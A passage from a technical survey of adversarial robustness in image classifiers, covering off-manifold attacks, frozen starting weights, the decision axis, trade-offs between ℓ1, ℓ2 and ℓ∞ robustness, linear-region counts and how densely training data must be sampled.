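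| Off-manifold, ℓ2 | k / √(J(d − k)τ²) | √(k/J) |
| Off-manifold, ℓ∞ | k√log(2(d − k)) / ((d − k)τ) | √(k log(2d)/d), which tends to 0 |
| On-manifold, ℓ2 | √(k / (J(2 + τ²))) | √(k/J) |
| On-manifold, ℓ∞ | (√k + τ√log(2k)) / (2 + τ²) | √k |

The clusters are about √k apart, but an ℓ2 perturbation needs to cover only about 1/√J of that distance. This is enough because the perturbation moves the input slightly towards every cluster of the other class at once, and the network adds up the effects. The off-manifold attack is no stronger than the on-manifold one in ℓ2 distance, but its ℓ∞ size becomes arbitrarily small as d grows, because the attacker can spread the change over more coordinates.

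The off-manifold direction in this proof depends only on the labels and offsets of the clusters. Two networks with different starting weights would share it, so attacks along it should transfer between them. Frozen weights cannot explain transfer because they keep their starting values, which differ between the two networks.

However, the proof requires the offsets to stand out clearly from the noise but be small compared with the distance between clusters. With the constants in the proof, two clusters can meet both conditions only if k is above 40 million, whereas Haldar and colleagues estimate the dimension of CIFAR-10 at between 9 and 32. The theorem is therefore a guide to how attack sizes scale, but it gives little information about their values for real images.

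### Do the unused weights matter in the end?

Haldar and colleagues argue that frozen weights are not the main cause of off-manifold attacks. Their argument relies on implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to favour particular solutions among the many that fit the data equally well. Once a ReLU network fits all its training data, gradient descent on the usual losses can keep reducing the loss by making the weights larger, so their size grows without limit. Lyu and Li proved that the direction of the weights approaches that of a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights for which yN(x) is at least 1 on every training input.

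At such a point, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. If the data lie exactly in a subspace, the sum does too, so the weights have no component perpendicular to the subspace. Haldar and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability Melamed and colleagues found depends on starting with large weights and stopping training after a finite time.

Both sets of theorems are correct. The frozen weights never change size, but the other weights grow, so the frozen ones matter relatively less over time. The bound on the label-flipping perturbation reflects this because it contains the factor N(x₀), which also grows. How much the frozen weights matter in practice depends on how fast the other weights grow.

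A version of the linear example gives an idea. Let the input have 10,000 coordinates, with one class at +100 and the other at −100 on the first axis and both at 0 on all the others. The half-gap r is then 100. With standard starting weights, the 9,999 unused weights have a total length of about 1. The first weight starts at 0, the loss is e^(−score), and the first step raises the score by 1. After t steps the score is about ln(1 + t), which gives these ℓ2 distances to the boundary:

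| Training steps | Score | Distance, unused weights of length 1 | Distance, unused weights of length 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 99.0 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 13.7 | 99.7 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 20.3 | 99.9 |

The best possible distance is 100. With standard starting weights, reaching even 50 would take about 10²⁵ steps. Starting with weights a hundred times smaller solves the problem almost immediately. The scale of the data also matters. If the classes were at +1 and −1, the standard weights would do little harm, since the distance would already be 0.99 out of a possible 1 after 1,000 steps.

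Progress can be this slow in non-linear networks too. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network of two ReLU neurons trained on two points, at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it, but for almost all starting weights the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. The position of the boundary is a fraction whose numerator settles at a value determined by the starting weights, while the denominator grows like ln(t). In more than 10% of the successful runs, getting within 0.01 of the best margin would require a denominator of about 100, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps. This example has no unused dimensions, so the lasting influence of the starting weights can reduce robustness even at codimension 0.

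In practice, training stops long before convergence. Haldar and colleagues trained their photograph classifiers for 20 passes through the data, to a loss of about 0.02, which corresponds to a typical score of only about 4. At this stage, the starting weights still matter wherever training on the data does not change them. Haldar and colleagues accept that these weights are "still a factor to consider" in practice.

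Whether leftover starting weights are the main factor in a network's vulnerability depends on the data. In a simulation of the cluster model, Haldar and colleagues cut the starting weights to a hundredth of their usual size, and in another run used strong weight decay. Each change improved robustness only slightly, unlike on exact subspaces, because the offsets between clusters were enough to keep the network vulnerable. Photographs probably resemble the cluster model more than an exact subspace, since few directions are truly constant across a whole dataset. This resemblance would explain why image networks remain easy to attack even though engineers routinely train them with weight decay.

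Even training to full convergence would not guarantee robustness. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite proofs that, for some data, the solutions favoured by implicit bias are far from the most robust ones. For other data and a modified ReLU, the favoured solutions are provably robust.

### Directions with a little variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) removes unused dimensions by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most. In practice, networks trained on the reduced images are still not robust, which suggests that unused dimensions are not the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. To explain this, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, redefine off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little, instead of not at all.

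Gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the data vary little, and not at all in directions where they do not vary. The curvature of the loss in each direction is roughly proportional to the variance of the data in that direction, and the direction with the highest curvature limits the step size, since larger steps would overshoot. Learning in a direction with a thousandth of the variance therefore takes about a thousand times as many steps.

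Slow learning in low-variance directions reduces robustness when the classes overlap in the high-variance directions. Haldar and colleagues give the example of distinguishing birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Having a beak distinguishes the birds from the insects, though this feature varies little within each group. A classifier quickly learns to use wing length but slowly learns to rely on the beak, so its boundary passes close to many examples for a long time. In a two-dimensional demonstration, a network reached 100% accuracy on training and test data within 100 passes through the training data, but its boundary kept moving to a more robust position long afterwards.

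Haldar and colleagues proved the difference in speed for linear classifiers and for two-layer networks without ReLU. They also report that real networks became much more robust when trained for much longer, or with second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss to take larger steps in flat directions. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, reduced these gains.

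Adversarial training acts on the unused weights directly, because an attack makes the unused coordinates non-zero. For a linear classifier with weights w and an ℓ∞ budget ε, the worst attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write the logistic loss on attacked inputs as

ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

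The derivative with respect to an unused weight is no longer 0, and each step pushes that weight towards 0. Training is still slow. Feng and Paudice prove that, for any constant step size, the classifier approaches the most robust direction with an error of order ln ln(t)/ln(t) after t steps, and they give a dataset of two points on which the error shrinks no faster.

### Padded digits and larger photographs

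Haldar, Xing and Song also tested the effect of extra dimensions on real images. They added a grey border to MNIST digits, which leaves the distances between images unchanged. A border three pixels wide enlarges a 28 by 28 image to 34 by 34 and raises d from 784 to 1,156. They trained a small convolutional network 30 times on each version. As the border grew, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network shrank, then levelled off. Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy fell as the border widened, both on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

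The ℓ2 result is more informative than the ℓ∞ result, because a fixed ℓ∞ budget ε allows an ℓ2 perturbation of up to ε√d. The three-pixel border alone raises this maximum by 21%, while the distance between the classes stays the same. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks would therefore probably fall somewhat even if the network's ℓ2 robustness had not changed. In simulations by Haldar and colleagues, multiplying the ℓ∞ attack size by √d gave much the same trend as the ℓ2 attacks.

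The padding experiment also fits the frozen-weight explanation better than the cluster model it was meant to support. Every image gets the same grey border, so the border contains no offsets that distinguish clusters. Training can change the weights on the border only as it changes a bias, so the random differences between those weights remain.

For photographs, Haldar and colleagues varied the resolution instead. They rescaled ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches to three sizes and trained a ResNet18 at each size. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy. The estimated dimension of the data hardly changed, while d grew 25-fold. The last column gives the length of the longest ℓ2 perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

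| Image width (pixels) | Input dimension (d) | Estimated k, by three methods | Longest ℓ2 perturbation at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 12, 21, 29 | 3.5 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 12, 22, 30 | 7.0 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 12, 23, 31 | 17.4 |

At the same ℓ∞ budget, networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable. That budget allows longer ℓ2 perturbations in larger images, but enlarging images also increases the ℓ2 distances between them, roughly in proportion to their width, so the longer perturbations alone do not explain the added vulnerability. A network that first shrank every image to 64 pixels would be about as robust at 320 pixels as at 64, so the trained networks must have used the extra pixels in a way that made them more vulnerable.

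Frozen first-layer weights are an unlikely cause here. A ResNet18 applies the same small filters at every position, so it has the same number of first-layer weights at every resolution, and training adjusts all of them. Resolution also changes how much of the picture each filter covers, which could affect robustness for reasons unrelated to codimension. The photographs show that vulnerability can rise with d while k stays nearly constant, but they isolate the mechanism less clearly than Melamed and colleagues' experiment with smaller starting weights.

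## What would the most robust decision boundary look like?

The most robust decision boundary, unlike one that a network learns, depends only on the class manifolds and the distance that limits the attacker.

### The decision axis

If a ball centered at a point c grows from radius 0 until it touches the data, then for almost every c it touches a single class first. The decision axis is the set of remaining points, where the ball touches two or more classes at the same moment.

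The distance from the data to the decision axis is exactly the half-gap r. If the ball around c has radius s when it touches two classes, the two points of contact are at most 2s apart. Points from different classes are at least 2r apart, so s is at least r. Equality holds at the midpoint of the closest pair a and b from different classes, which are 2r apart. A ball growing around this midpoint reaches a and b at radius r, and it can't reach any other data sooner. A data point less than r from the midpoint would be less than 2r from both a and b, and its class would differ from that of at least one of them, contradicting the minimum distance of 2r between classes.

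No boundary can do better than r, because at any larger radius the tubes around the two closest classes overlap. Other boundaries can match r, because a boundary can lie in different places wherever the classes are more than 2r apart.

The decision axis of two equal circles side by side is the straight line midway between them, which is also the maximum-margin line that a support vector machine computes. For the two parallel sheets, it is the flat set x_d = 1. For concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, it is the circle of radius 2. The decision axis therefore extends the idea of a maximum margin to curved classes.

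With two classes A and B, a simple score has the decision axis as its boundary. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, use

f(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B))

This score is +1 on A, −1 on B and 0 on the axis. Moving x by one unit changes each distance by at most 1, and the two distances sum to at least 2r, so the score changes by at most 1/r per unit. A point on A or B must therefore again move at least r to reach the boundary. Computing f requires the complete manifolds, but the boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the decision axis as the sample becomes denser.

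### Two spheres and a cube

The same definition works for any norm (way of measuring distance), but the growing ball changes shape. In ℓ∞, it is a cube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used this to show that the decision axis depends on the norm, taking two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii r₁ < r₂, as their classes. The ℓ2 decision axis is the sphere midway between them.

To find a point on the ℓ∞ axis, rest a cube with half-side Δ on the north pole of the inner sphere, (0, …, 0, r₁), and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is (0, …, 0, r₁ + Δ) and one upper corner is (Δ, …, Δ, r₁ + 2Δ). Since the corner lies on the outer sphere,

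(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂²

and solving for Δ gives

Δ = ( −2r₁ + √(r₁² + 3r₂² + d(r₂² − r₁²)) ) / (d + 3)

The centre of the cube is on the ℓ∞ axis and only Δ above the inner sphere. A cube's corners are √d times as far from its centre as its faces are, so in many dimensions a small cube is enough to span the gap. For radii 1 and 3, the ℓ2 half-gap is 1 in every dimension, but Δ shrinks roughly as 2.8/√d:

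| Input dimension (d) | ℓ2 distance from the inner sphere to this point of the ℓ∞ axis (Δ) | ℓ∞ half-gap (1/√d) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 3,072 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In 500 dimensions, an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.12 can therefore fool a classifier whose boundary is the ℓ∞ axis, although another boundary would withstand any ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks on the spheres with a method for provable ℓ∞ robustness, and these networks became less robust to ℓ2 attacks as d rose.

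They conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. This is correct, but the spheres do not prove it, because the theorem shows only that the two axes differ. The spheres are closest in ℓ∞ distance along the diagonals, where all coordinates change equally, and the midway sphere divides that distance in half. It therefore achieves the best possible worst-case distance in both norms.

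Two points in the plane are enough to prove that a boundary optimal in ℓ∞ can be suboptimal in ℓ2. Let one class be (0, 0) and the other (2, 1). The ℓ∞ half-gap is 1, so an ℓ∞-optimal boundary must separate the two squares of half-side 1 around the points. The squares share the edge from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so the boundary must contain that edge. But (1, 0) is at ℓ2 distance 1 from the first point, and the ℓ2 half-gap is √5/2, or about 1.12. Any ℓ∞-optimal boundary is therefore at least a tenth less robust in ℓ2 than the best possible boundary.

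### Training in one norm and attacking in another

The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε also has radius ε. So a network that withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations only up to 0.031, whereas the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Whether the network withstands larger ℓ2 perturbations depends on where the decision boundary lies outside the ℓ∞ ball.

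Schott and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Its accuracy fell to 35% under ℓ2 attacks and to 0% under attacks that change only a few pixels. Schott and colleagues described the defence as overfitting to the ℓ∞ distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree, and argue that the network learned a boundary suited to the ℓ∞ norm rather than the norms used in these attacks, as it was trained to do.

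In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found a more specific cause on MNIST. The first layer of their ℓ∞-trained network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about ε. Most pixels in a digit image are 0, so an ℓ∞ attack can't raise them above the threshold, but an ℓ2 attack can by concentrating its perturbation on a few pixels.

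Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in a simple statistical model the conflict affects every possible classifier. In this model, one feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and d other noisy features are each weakly correlated with it. Small ℓ∞ changes cannot flip the strong feature, but an attacker who may change one feature by a large amount can. The sum of the weak features is robust to that attacker but not to one who shifts them all slightly. At the attack budgets in the theorem, no classifier has a lower average error over the two attacks than a constant classifier. If the strong feature is sometimes wrong, the two classes overlap, so the half-gap is 0 and the theorem does not carry over to separated manifolds.

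For real images, the usual measure is union accuracy, the share of test images on which no attack in any of the chosen norms succeeds. The norms normally include ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image from one extreme to the other.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a ResNet-18 trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. It labelled 48.1% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks and 59.8% under ℓ2 attacks, but only 7.7% under ℓ1 attacks. Three more passes through the data, with only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, raised its union accuracy, the share of images it labelled correctly under all three attack types, from 7.7% to 42.2%. They left out ℓ2 attacks because a linear classifier that is robust on the ℓ1 ball and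 the ℓ∞ ball is also robust at every point between them. At the usual budgets, the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the union of the two balls has a radius of about 0.22. Including the points in between increases that radius to 0.61, which exceeds the 0.5 required.

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds a penalty that keeps a network's outputs similar under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. *S2O* (2026) combines RAMP with a method that reduces correlations between weights.

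| Method | Images | Budgets (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | 7.8, none, 4/255 | 61.1% |
| Croce and Hein (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-10 | 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 42.2% |
| Jiang and Singh (large network) | CIFAR-10 | 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 53.3% |
| Jiang and Singh | ImageNet | 255, 2, 4/255 | 29.1% |
| *S2O* (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-10 | 12, 0.5, 2/255 | 59.9% |
| *S2O* (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-10 | 12, 1.5, 8/255 | 37.5% |

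Progress has been slow. Jiang and Singh had already reached 37.1% at the last set of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image to one of several specialised networks, reports 39.65% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet and 18.23% on CIFAR-100. Most published defences still target one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and found that their accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower in the worst norm than in ℓ∞.

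Most of the shortfall in these figures is already present with a single norm, and the conflict between norms explains only a small part of it. Tramèr and Boneh's separately trained networks reached 71.0% against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1, so a single network with no trade-off could have reached at most 66.2%, about five points above the actual result. Croce and Hein's extra training reduced ℓ∞ accuracy by about four points. Jiang and Singh's best CIFAR-10 network classifies only 54.7% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks alone, barely more than its union accuracy.

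One theoretical result also suggests that the conflict is mild when ε is small. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the boundary that is optimal under attack with the one that makes the fewest errors on unperturbed data. If the boundary can take any shape, the distance between the two is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the second boundary is smooth enough. This holds for every norm, so the boundaries that are optimal under attack for different norms must also be close to each other. The proof assumes that the data fill the space around the boundary (codimension 0). The theorem does not apply to separated manifolds, because every boundary that lies in the empty gap between them makes no errors on unperturbed data.

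### How many flat pieces does a robust boundary need?

A network may also be unable to represent the best boundary. A ReLU network divides the input space into convex regions and computes a linear function on each, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces, at most one per region. For example, its boundary between two concentric circles in the plane is a polygon.

If the polygon has to be robust at budget ε, it must fit between the circles of radius r₁ + ε and r₂ − ε. The longest side that fits touches the inner circle at its midpoint and the outer circle at both ends. Seen from the centre, it spans an angle of 2 arccos((r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε)). The sides must together cover the full 2π, so

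number of sides ≥ π / arccos( (r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε) )

For radii 1 and 3, a triangle is enough to separate the classes. The polygon needs at least 8 sides to be robust at ε = 0.9, and 23 at ε = 0.99. As ε approaches its limit r, the number of sides grows as 1/√τ, where τ = r − ε.

The difficulty comes from building a curve out of straight pieces. If the classifier also receives x₁² + x₂² as a third input, a single flat boundary separates the circles at every ε below 1.

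Khoury and Hadfield-Menell extended the argument to spheres in d dimensions. The midway sphere has radius R = r₁ + r. A robust boundary must lie in the shell between radii R − τ and R + τ. By Pythagoras, each flat piece fits inside a (d − 1)-dimensional ball of radius √((R + τ)² − (R − τ)²) = 2√(Rτ). The boundary encloses the inner surface of the shell, so its area is at least that of a sphere of radius R − τ. Dividing this minimum area by the largest possible area of one piece gives a lower bound on N, the number of linear regions.

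The printed proof contains a slip at this step: it uses the area of a sphere of radius R instead of R − τ. With the correct radius, the bound is

N ≥ 2√π · Γ((d + 1)/2)/Γ(d/2) · ( (R − τ)² / (4τR) )^((d − 1)/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The printed version has R/(4τ) in the last bracket. For radii 1 and 3 and ε = 0.9, the corrected bound is about 6,800 regions at d = 10, compared with 10,800 in the printed version, and about 6 × 10³³ at d = 100. It grows exponentially with d only if τ is below 0.172R, which here means an ε above 0.66.

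The printed bound is still true, because the angle argument for circles also works for spheres. Seen from the centre, a flat piece covers only directions within an angle θ of some central direction, where cos θ = (r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε), and the pieces must together cover every direction. Comparing areas on the unit sphere gives a bound at least as large as the printed one, and also gives N ≥ 2/(sin θ)^(d − 1), which grows exponentially with d even at ε = 0. Flat pieces are therefore an inefficient way to separate spheres even without robustness, and requiring robustness makes them far less efficient. For radii 1 and 3, the exponential bound rises by a factor of 1.06 per dimension at ε = 0 and 2.35 at ε = 0.9.

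### From regions to weights

A deep network can have far more linear regions than weights, so exponentially many regions do not imply exponentially many weights. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite a result by Raghu and colleagues that allows up to about h^(2ℓ) regions in the plane for ℓ layers of h units. A small ReLU network can also approximate the square of one number very accurately, and adding the outputs of d such networks gives nearly x₁² + … + x_d², which separates the spheres robustly.

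Li and colleagues bound the number of weights a robust network needs. They place points on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with neighbours at least 2r apart, and give each point a random label. They then move each point very slightly above or below x_d = ½, depending on its label. A flat boundary at x_d = ½ classifies every point correctly, but a tiny vertical perturbation can push points across it. A robust classifier has to ignore the vertical shifts and reproduce the random labels from the grid positions alone. With r = 0.05 there are 10^(d−1) positions, and a network can reproduce arbitrary labels for that many points only if its number of weights is exponential in d. This holds for every positive ε below r, even if the network is allowed to fail on a small constant share of the points.

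The theorem shows that a wide gap and a simple non-robust solution do not guarantee a small robust network. But it describes the worst case, and nothing suggests that photographs resemble randomly labelled points on an exponentially large grid. For data on a k-dimensional manifold, Li and colleagues prove that a network of size roughly exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent, is enough to resist attacks that stay on the manifold. Their result gives no upper limit on the size needed to resist off-manifold attacks.

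A network needs far fewer weights to be robust on the training set alone. For ε below r/2, Li and colleagues show that about N × d weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for robustness around N training points. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, N × d is around 150 million. They conjecture that this difference in network size explains why adversarially trained networks can resist nearly all attacks on their training images but fail on many test images.

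## How densely must the data be sampled for a classifier to be robust?

A learner's robustness depends on how closely its finite training set covers the class manifolds. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell worked out how dense the sample must be for the nearest-neighbour classifier and for the ideal ball learner, their theoretical model of adversarial training, to be robust. The ball learner correctly labels every point within the half-gap r of a training point and may give any label elsewhere.

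The radius r is the largest at which balls around points of different classes cannot overlap. The ideal learner does better inside these balls than real adversarial training, which uses a radius chosen in advance and never stops every attack. The model includes no assumptions about the classifier outside the balls.

### Two sufficient conditions

Suppose that ε is positive and less than r, and that the training set is a δ-cover, so that every point of the data manifold has a training point within distance δ. Then every point of the ε-tube gets the correct label

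- from the nearest-neighbour classifier if δ ≤ 2(r − ε)
- from the ideal ball learner if δ ≤ r − ε.

The proof follows a single point q in the tube around class manifold Mᵢ.

1. By the definition of the tube, some point p of Mᵢ is within ε of q.
2. Some training point x is within δ of p. All other classes are at least 2r from p, and δ is less than 2r, so x belongs to class i.
3. The route from q to x through p has length at most ε + δ. By the triangle inequality, ‖q − x‖ ≤ ε + δ.
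4. A training point z of any other class is at least 2r from p, and q is at most ε closer to it than p is. Therefore ‖q − z‖ ≥ 2r − ε.

The nearest-neighbour classifier classifies q correctly if x is closer to q than every such z. This is guaranteed if ε + δ ≤ 2r − ε, which rearranges to the first condition. (At equality x and z can tie, so δ should be strictly smaller.) The ball learner classifies q correctly if q lies within r of x, which is guaranteed if ε + δ ≤ r.

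The argument works in any norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state it for every ℓp distance with p > 0, but the proof uses the triangle inequality, which fails for p < 1, so it covers only p ≥ 1.

An example with two intervals on a line shows that neither condition can be relaxed in general. One class ends at 0 and the other begins at 2r, with training points at −δ and 2r. The point at ε belongs to the first class's tube, and it is ε + δ from that class's training point and 2r − ε from the other class's.

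For CIFAR-10, the distance between the closest images from different classes limits r to at most about 0.106 in ℓ∞ distance. With the usual ε of 0.031, the nearest-neighbour condition requires a δ of at most 0.15. For every possible photograph of a cat, the training set would need another that differs by no more than 38 steps on the 255-step colour scale at any pixel. The ball learner would need one within 19 steps. Almost any two photographs differ by more than 38 steps at some pixel, so real training sets fall far short of both conditions.

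### The conditions on two flat sheets

The two parallel sheets, with r = 1, allow sparser samples than the general conditions do. At a point away from the edges, the perturbation from p to q is perpendicular to the sheet, while the step from p to x runs along it. Pythagoras' theorem therefore replaces the triangle inequality:

‖q − x‖ ≤ √(ε² + δ²)

The other sheet is still at least 2 − ε away. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs ε² + δ² ≤ (2 − ε)². The ε² cancels, leaving δ² ≤ 4 − 4ε, or

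δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε)

The ball learner needs ε² + δ² ≤ 1, or

δ ≤ √(1 − ε²)

On the sheets, these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If the gap around p is wider than they allow, the point at height ε above p is closest to a training point on the other sheet, directly opposite p. With the ball learner, the point above p then lies outside every ball, so the learner may mislabel it. Both conditions are slightly stricter near the edges, which the published proof doesn't mention.

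| ε | Nearest neighbour, any manifold | Nearest neighbour, sheets | Ball learner, any manifold | Ball learner, sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The table gives the largest allowed δ. For large ε, the general conditions are far stricter than necessary for flat data. At ε = 0.9, they require δ to be about three times smaller than nearest neighbours needs, which for k = 20 means about ten billion times as many samples.

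### The exponential gap

The number of samples in the smallest δ-cover of a flat k-dimensional sheet, its covering number, grows in proportion to 1/δᵏ, because each sample covers a k-dimensional ball of radius δ. The sheet's volume and the constant of proportionality are the same for both rules, so they cancel in the ratio:

samples for the ball learner / samples for nearest neighbours = ( 2√(1 − ε) / √(1 − ε²) )ᵏ

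Since √(1 − ε²) = √(1 − ε) · √(1 + ε), this simplifies to

2ᵏ (1 + ε)^(−k/2)

For ε below 1, the ratio is more than 2^(k/2). At ε = 0.5, it is about 2.7 for k = 2 and about 18,000 for k = 20.

The cancellation is exact only in the limit of sheets much larger than δ. If a sheet is so small that one sample covers it under either rule, the ratio is 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) make the safer claim that the ratio grows at least in proportion to 2^(k/2).

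### Why Voronoi cells reach further than balls

Both rules extend the label of a training point to a region around it, and the shapes of these regions explain the gap. A ball of radius 1 centred on the sheet narrows with height, and at height ε above the sheet its cross-section parallel to the sheet has radius √(1 − ε²). The centres must therefore be close enough together for these smaller cross-sections to leave no holes at that height. By contrast, a Voronoi cell on the sheets keeps its full width until it approaches the midpoint between the classes.

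Curved manifolds have long cells too. Shewchuk uses the fact that, however dense the sample is, the cell of a training point v contains a (d − k)-dimensional disk perpendicular to the manifold. The disk's radius is the local feature size at v, which is the distance from v to the medial axis.

If ρ is the local feature size at v, then any ball of radius ρ tangent to the manifold at v contains no other part of the manifold. Let z be a point at distance t less than ρ from v, in a direction perpendicular to the manifold. The ball of radius t around z is also tangent to the manifold at v, and it fits inside the ball of radius ρ centered in the same direction. The smaller ball therefore contains no other part of the manifold, so no training point can be closer to z than v is.

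Adding samples does not shorten the cell in these d − k directions, but it does shrink the cell along the manifold, because every manifold point in the cell must be within δ of v. A dense sample thus produces cells that are thin in k directions and long in the others. *Voronoi Cells of Varieties* (Cifuentes, Ranestad and colleagues, 2018) studies the limit in which every point of the manifold is a sample, for manifolds defined by polynomial equations. Each cell is then a convex set in the normal space. For a curve in three dimensions it is a flat region perpendicular to the curve, and for a surface it is a line segment or a ray.

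The nearest-neighbour condition depends only on r, so the small local feature size of a sharply bent manifold does not affect it. A point beyond the end of one cell may fall into the cell of another training point of the same class. Bending does indirectly increase the number of samples needed, because a manifold that folds back and forth has more volume to cover.

### What the gap depends on

The input dimension d does not appear in either condition or in the ratio. Adding coordinates that are always 0 leaves every distance between training points unchanged, so the same sample remains a δ-cover. The proof works just as well at codimension 1, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell introduce the result as showing that the ball learner is "sample inefficient in high codimensions". The gap is exponential in k, the dimension of the manifold. Codimension matters for a separate result about how much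 of the tube's volume the balls fill.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proves a different kind of gap, which does depend on the input dimension d. In its statistical model, robustness against ℓ∞ perturbations of constant size requires about √d times as many samples as ordinary accuracy, up to a logarithmic factor. No learning algorithm can avoid this gap, whereas the geometric gap is only between two particular rules.

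The ratio also depends heavily on letting the ball learner label points outside its balls arbitrarily. As ε approaches 0, the ratio rises to 2ᵏ, or about a million for k = 20. In that limit there is no attack, and the extra samples only stop the learner from mislabelling unperturbed data between its balls. Real networks label most unseen test images correctly, so they must be much more accurate between training points than the ball learner is assumed to be.

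The nearest-neighbour classifier is an ideal ball learner. If q is within r of a training point x, any training point of another class is at least 2r from x. It is therefore at least r from q, so it cannot be closer to q than x is. The theorem thus compares the worst classifier that is right on all the balls with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is also right on them. It gives no reason to expect every method trained on balls to need the larger sample.

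A linear classifier can do better than either rule. Suppose each sheet has one training point and the two points are directly opposite each other. The balls of radius 1 around them touch at x_d = 1, and the only flat boundary that separates the balls is the decision axis. A linear classifier that classifies both balls correctly is therefore robust at every ε below 1, with only two samples. The ball learner does worse because it is not biased toward simple boundaries.

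The nearest-neighbour condition pessimistically assumes that training points on the other sheet sit directly opposite the gaps between samples. If both sheets have the same pattern of samples, a perturbed point is equally far sideways from the nearest sample on each sheet. Its height alone then determines how it is classified, and the classifier is right at every ε below 1, however sparse the pattern. The ball learner gains nothing from matching patterns, so the assumption makes the difference between the two learners' data needs look smaller. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the same grid on both sheets in their experiments, and nearest neighbours were perfectly robust at every ε, although a sample with δ = 1 guarantees this only up to ε = 0.75.

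### The price of a cover

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also give an explicit cover. They place samples on a regular grid with spacing Δ. The points furthest from the samples are the centres of the grid's small cubes, at a distance of √k Δ/2. Setting this equal to δ gives a spacing of 2δ/√k, so a k-dimensional cube of side L takes about

( √k L / (2δ) )ᵏ

samples. The next table uses the flat-sheet conditions at ε = 0.5r and a side of 20r, the size of the sheets in the experiments. The counts are for one class.

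| k | Nearest neighbour | Ball learner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 270 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 990,000 | 11 million | 12 |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 135 |
| 20 | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³⁴ | 18,000 |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and k for such a class is about 20 by one estimate. If the class manifold resembled this cube, 5,000 images would be far too few, even for the better of the two rules.

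A grid is an inefficient cover in many dimensions, but even the best arrangement would need too many samples. A 20-dimensional ball of radius δ has volume 0.0258 δ²⁰. Dividing the cube's volume by the ball's shows that any cover for nearest neighbours needs at least 4 × 10²⁴ samples. For the ball learner, the minimum is about 7 × 10²⁸.

These numbers depend strongly on L/r, the ratio of the manifold's width to the half-gap. For a 20-dimensional cube of side 0.63r, nearest neighbours needs only one sample, at the centre. Real class manifolds are certainly not cubes, and they may be wide in a few directions and narrow in most. The theorem also allows no errors anywhere in the tube. The table therefore can't be used to predict how many photographs a real classifier needs, but it does show that improving on the ball learner by a factor of 18,000 does not guarantee a practical method.

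### Uneven and noisy samples

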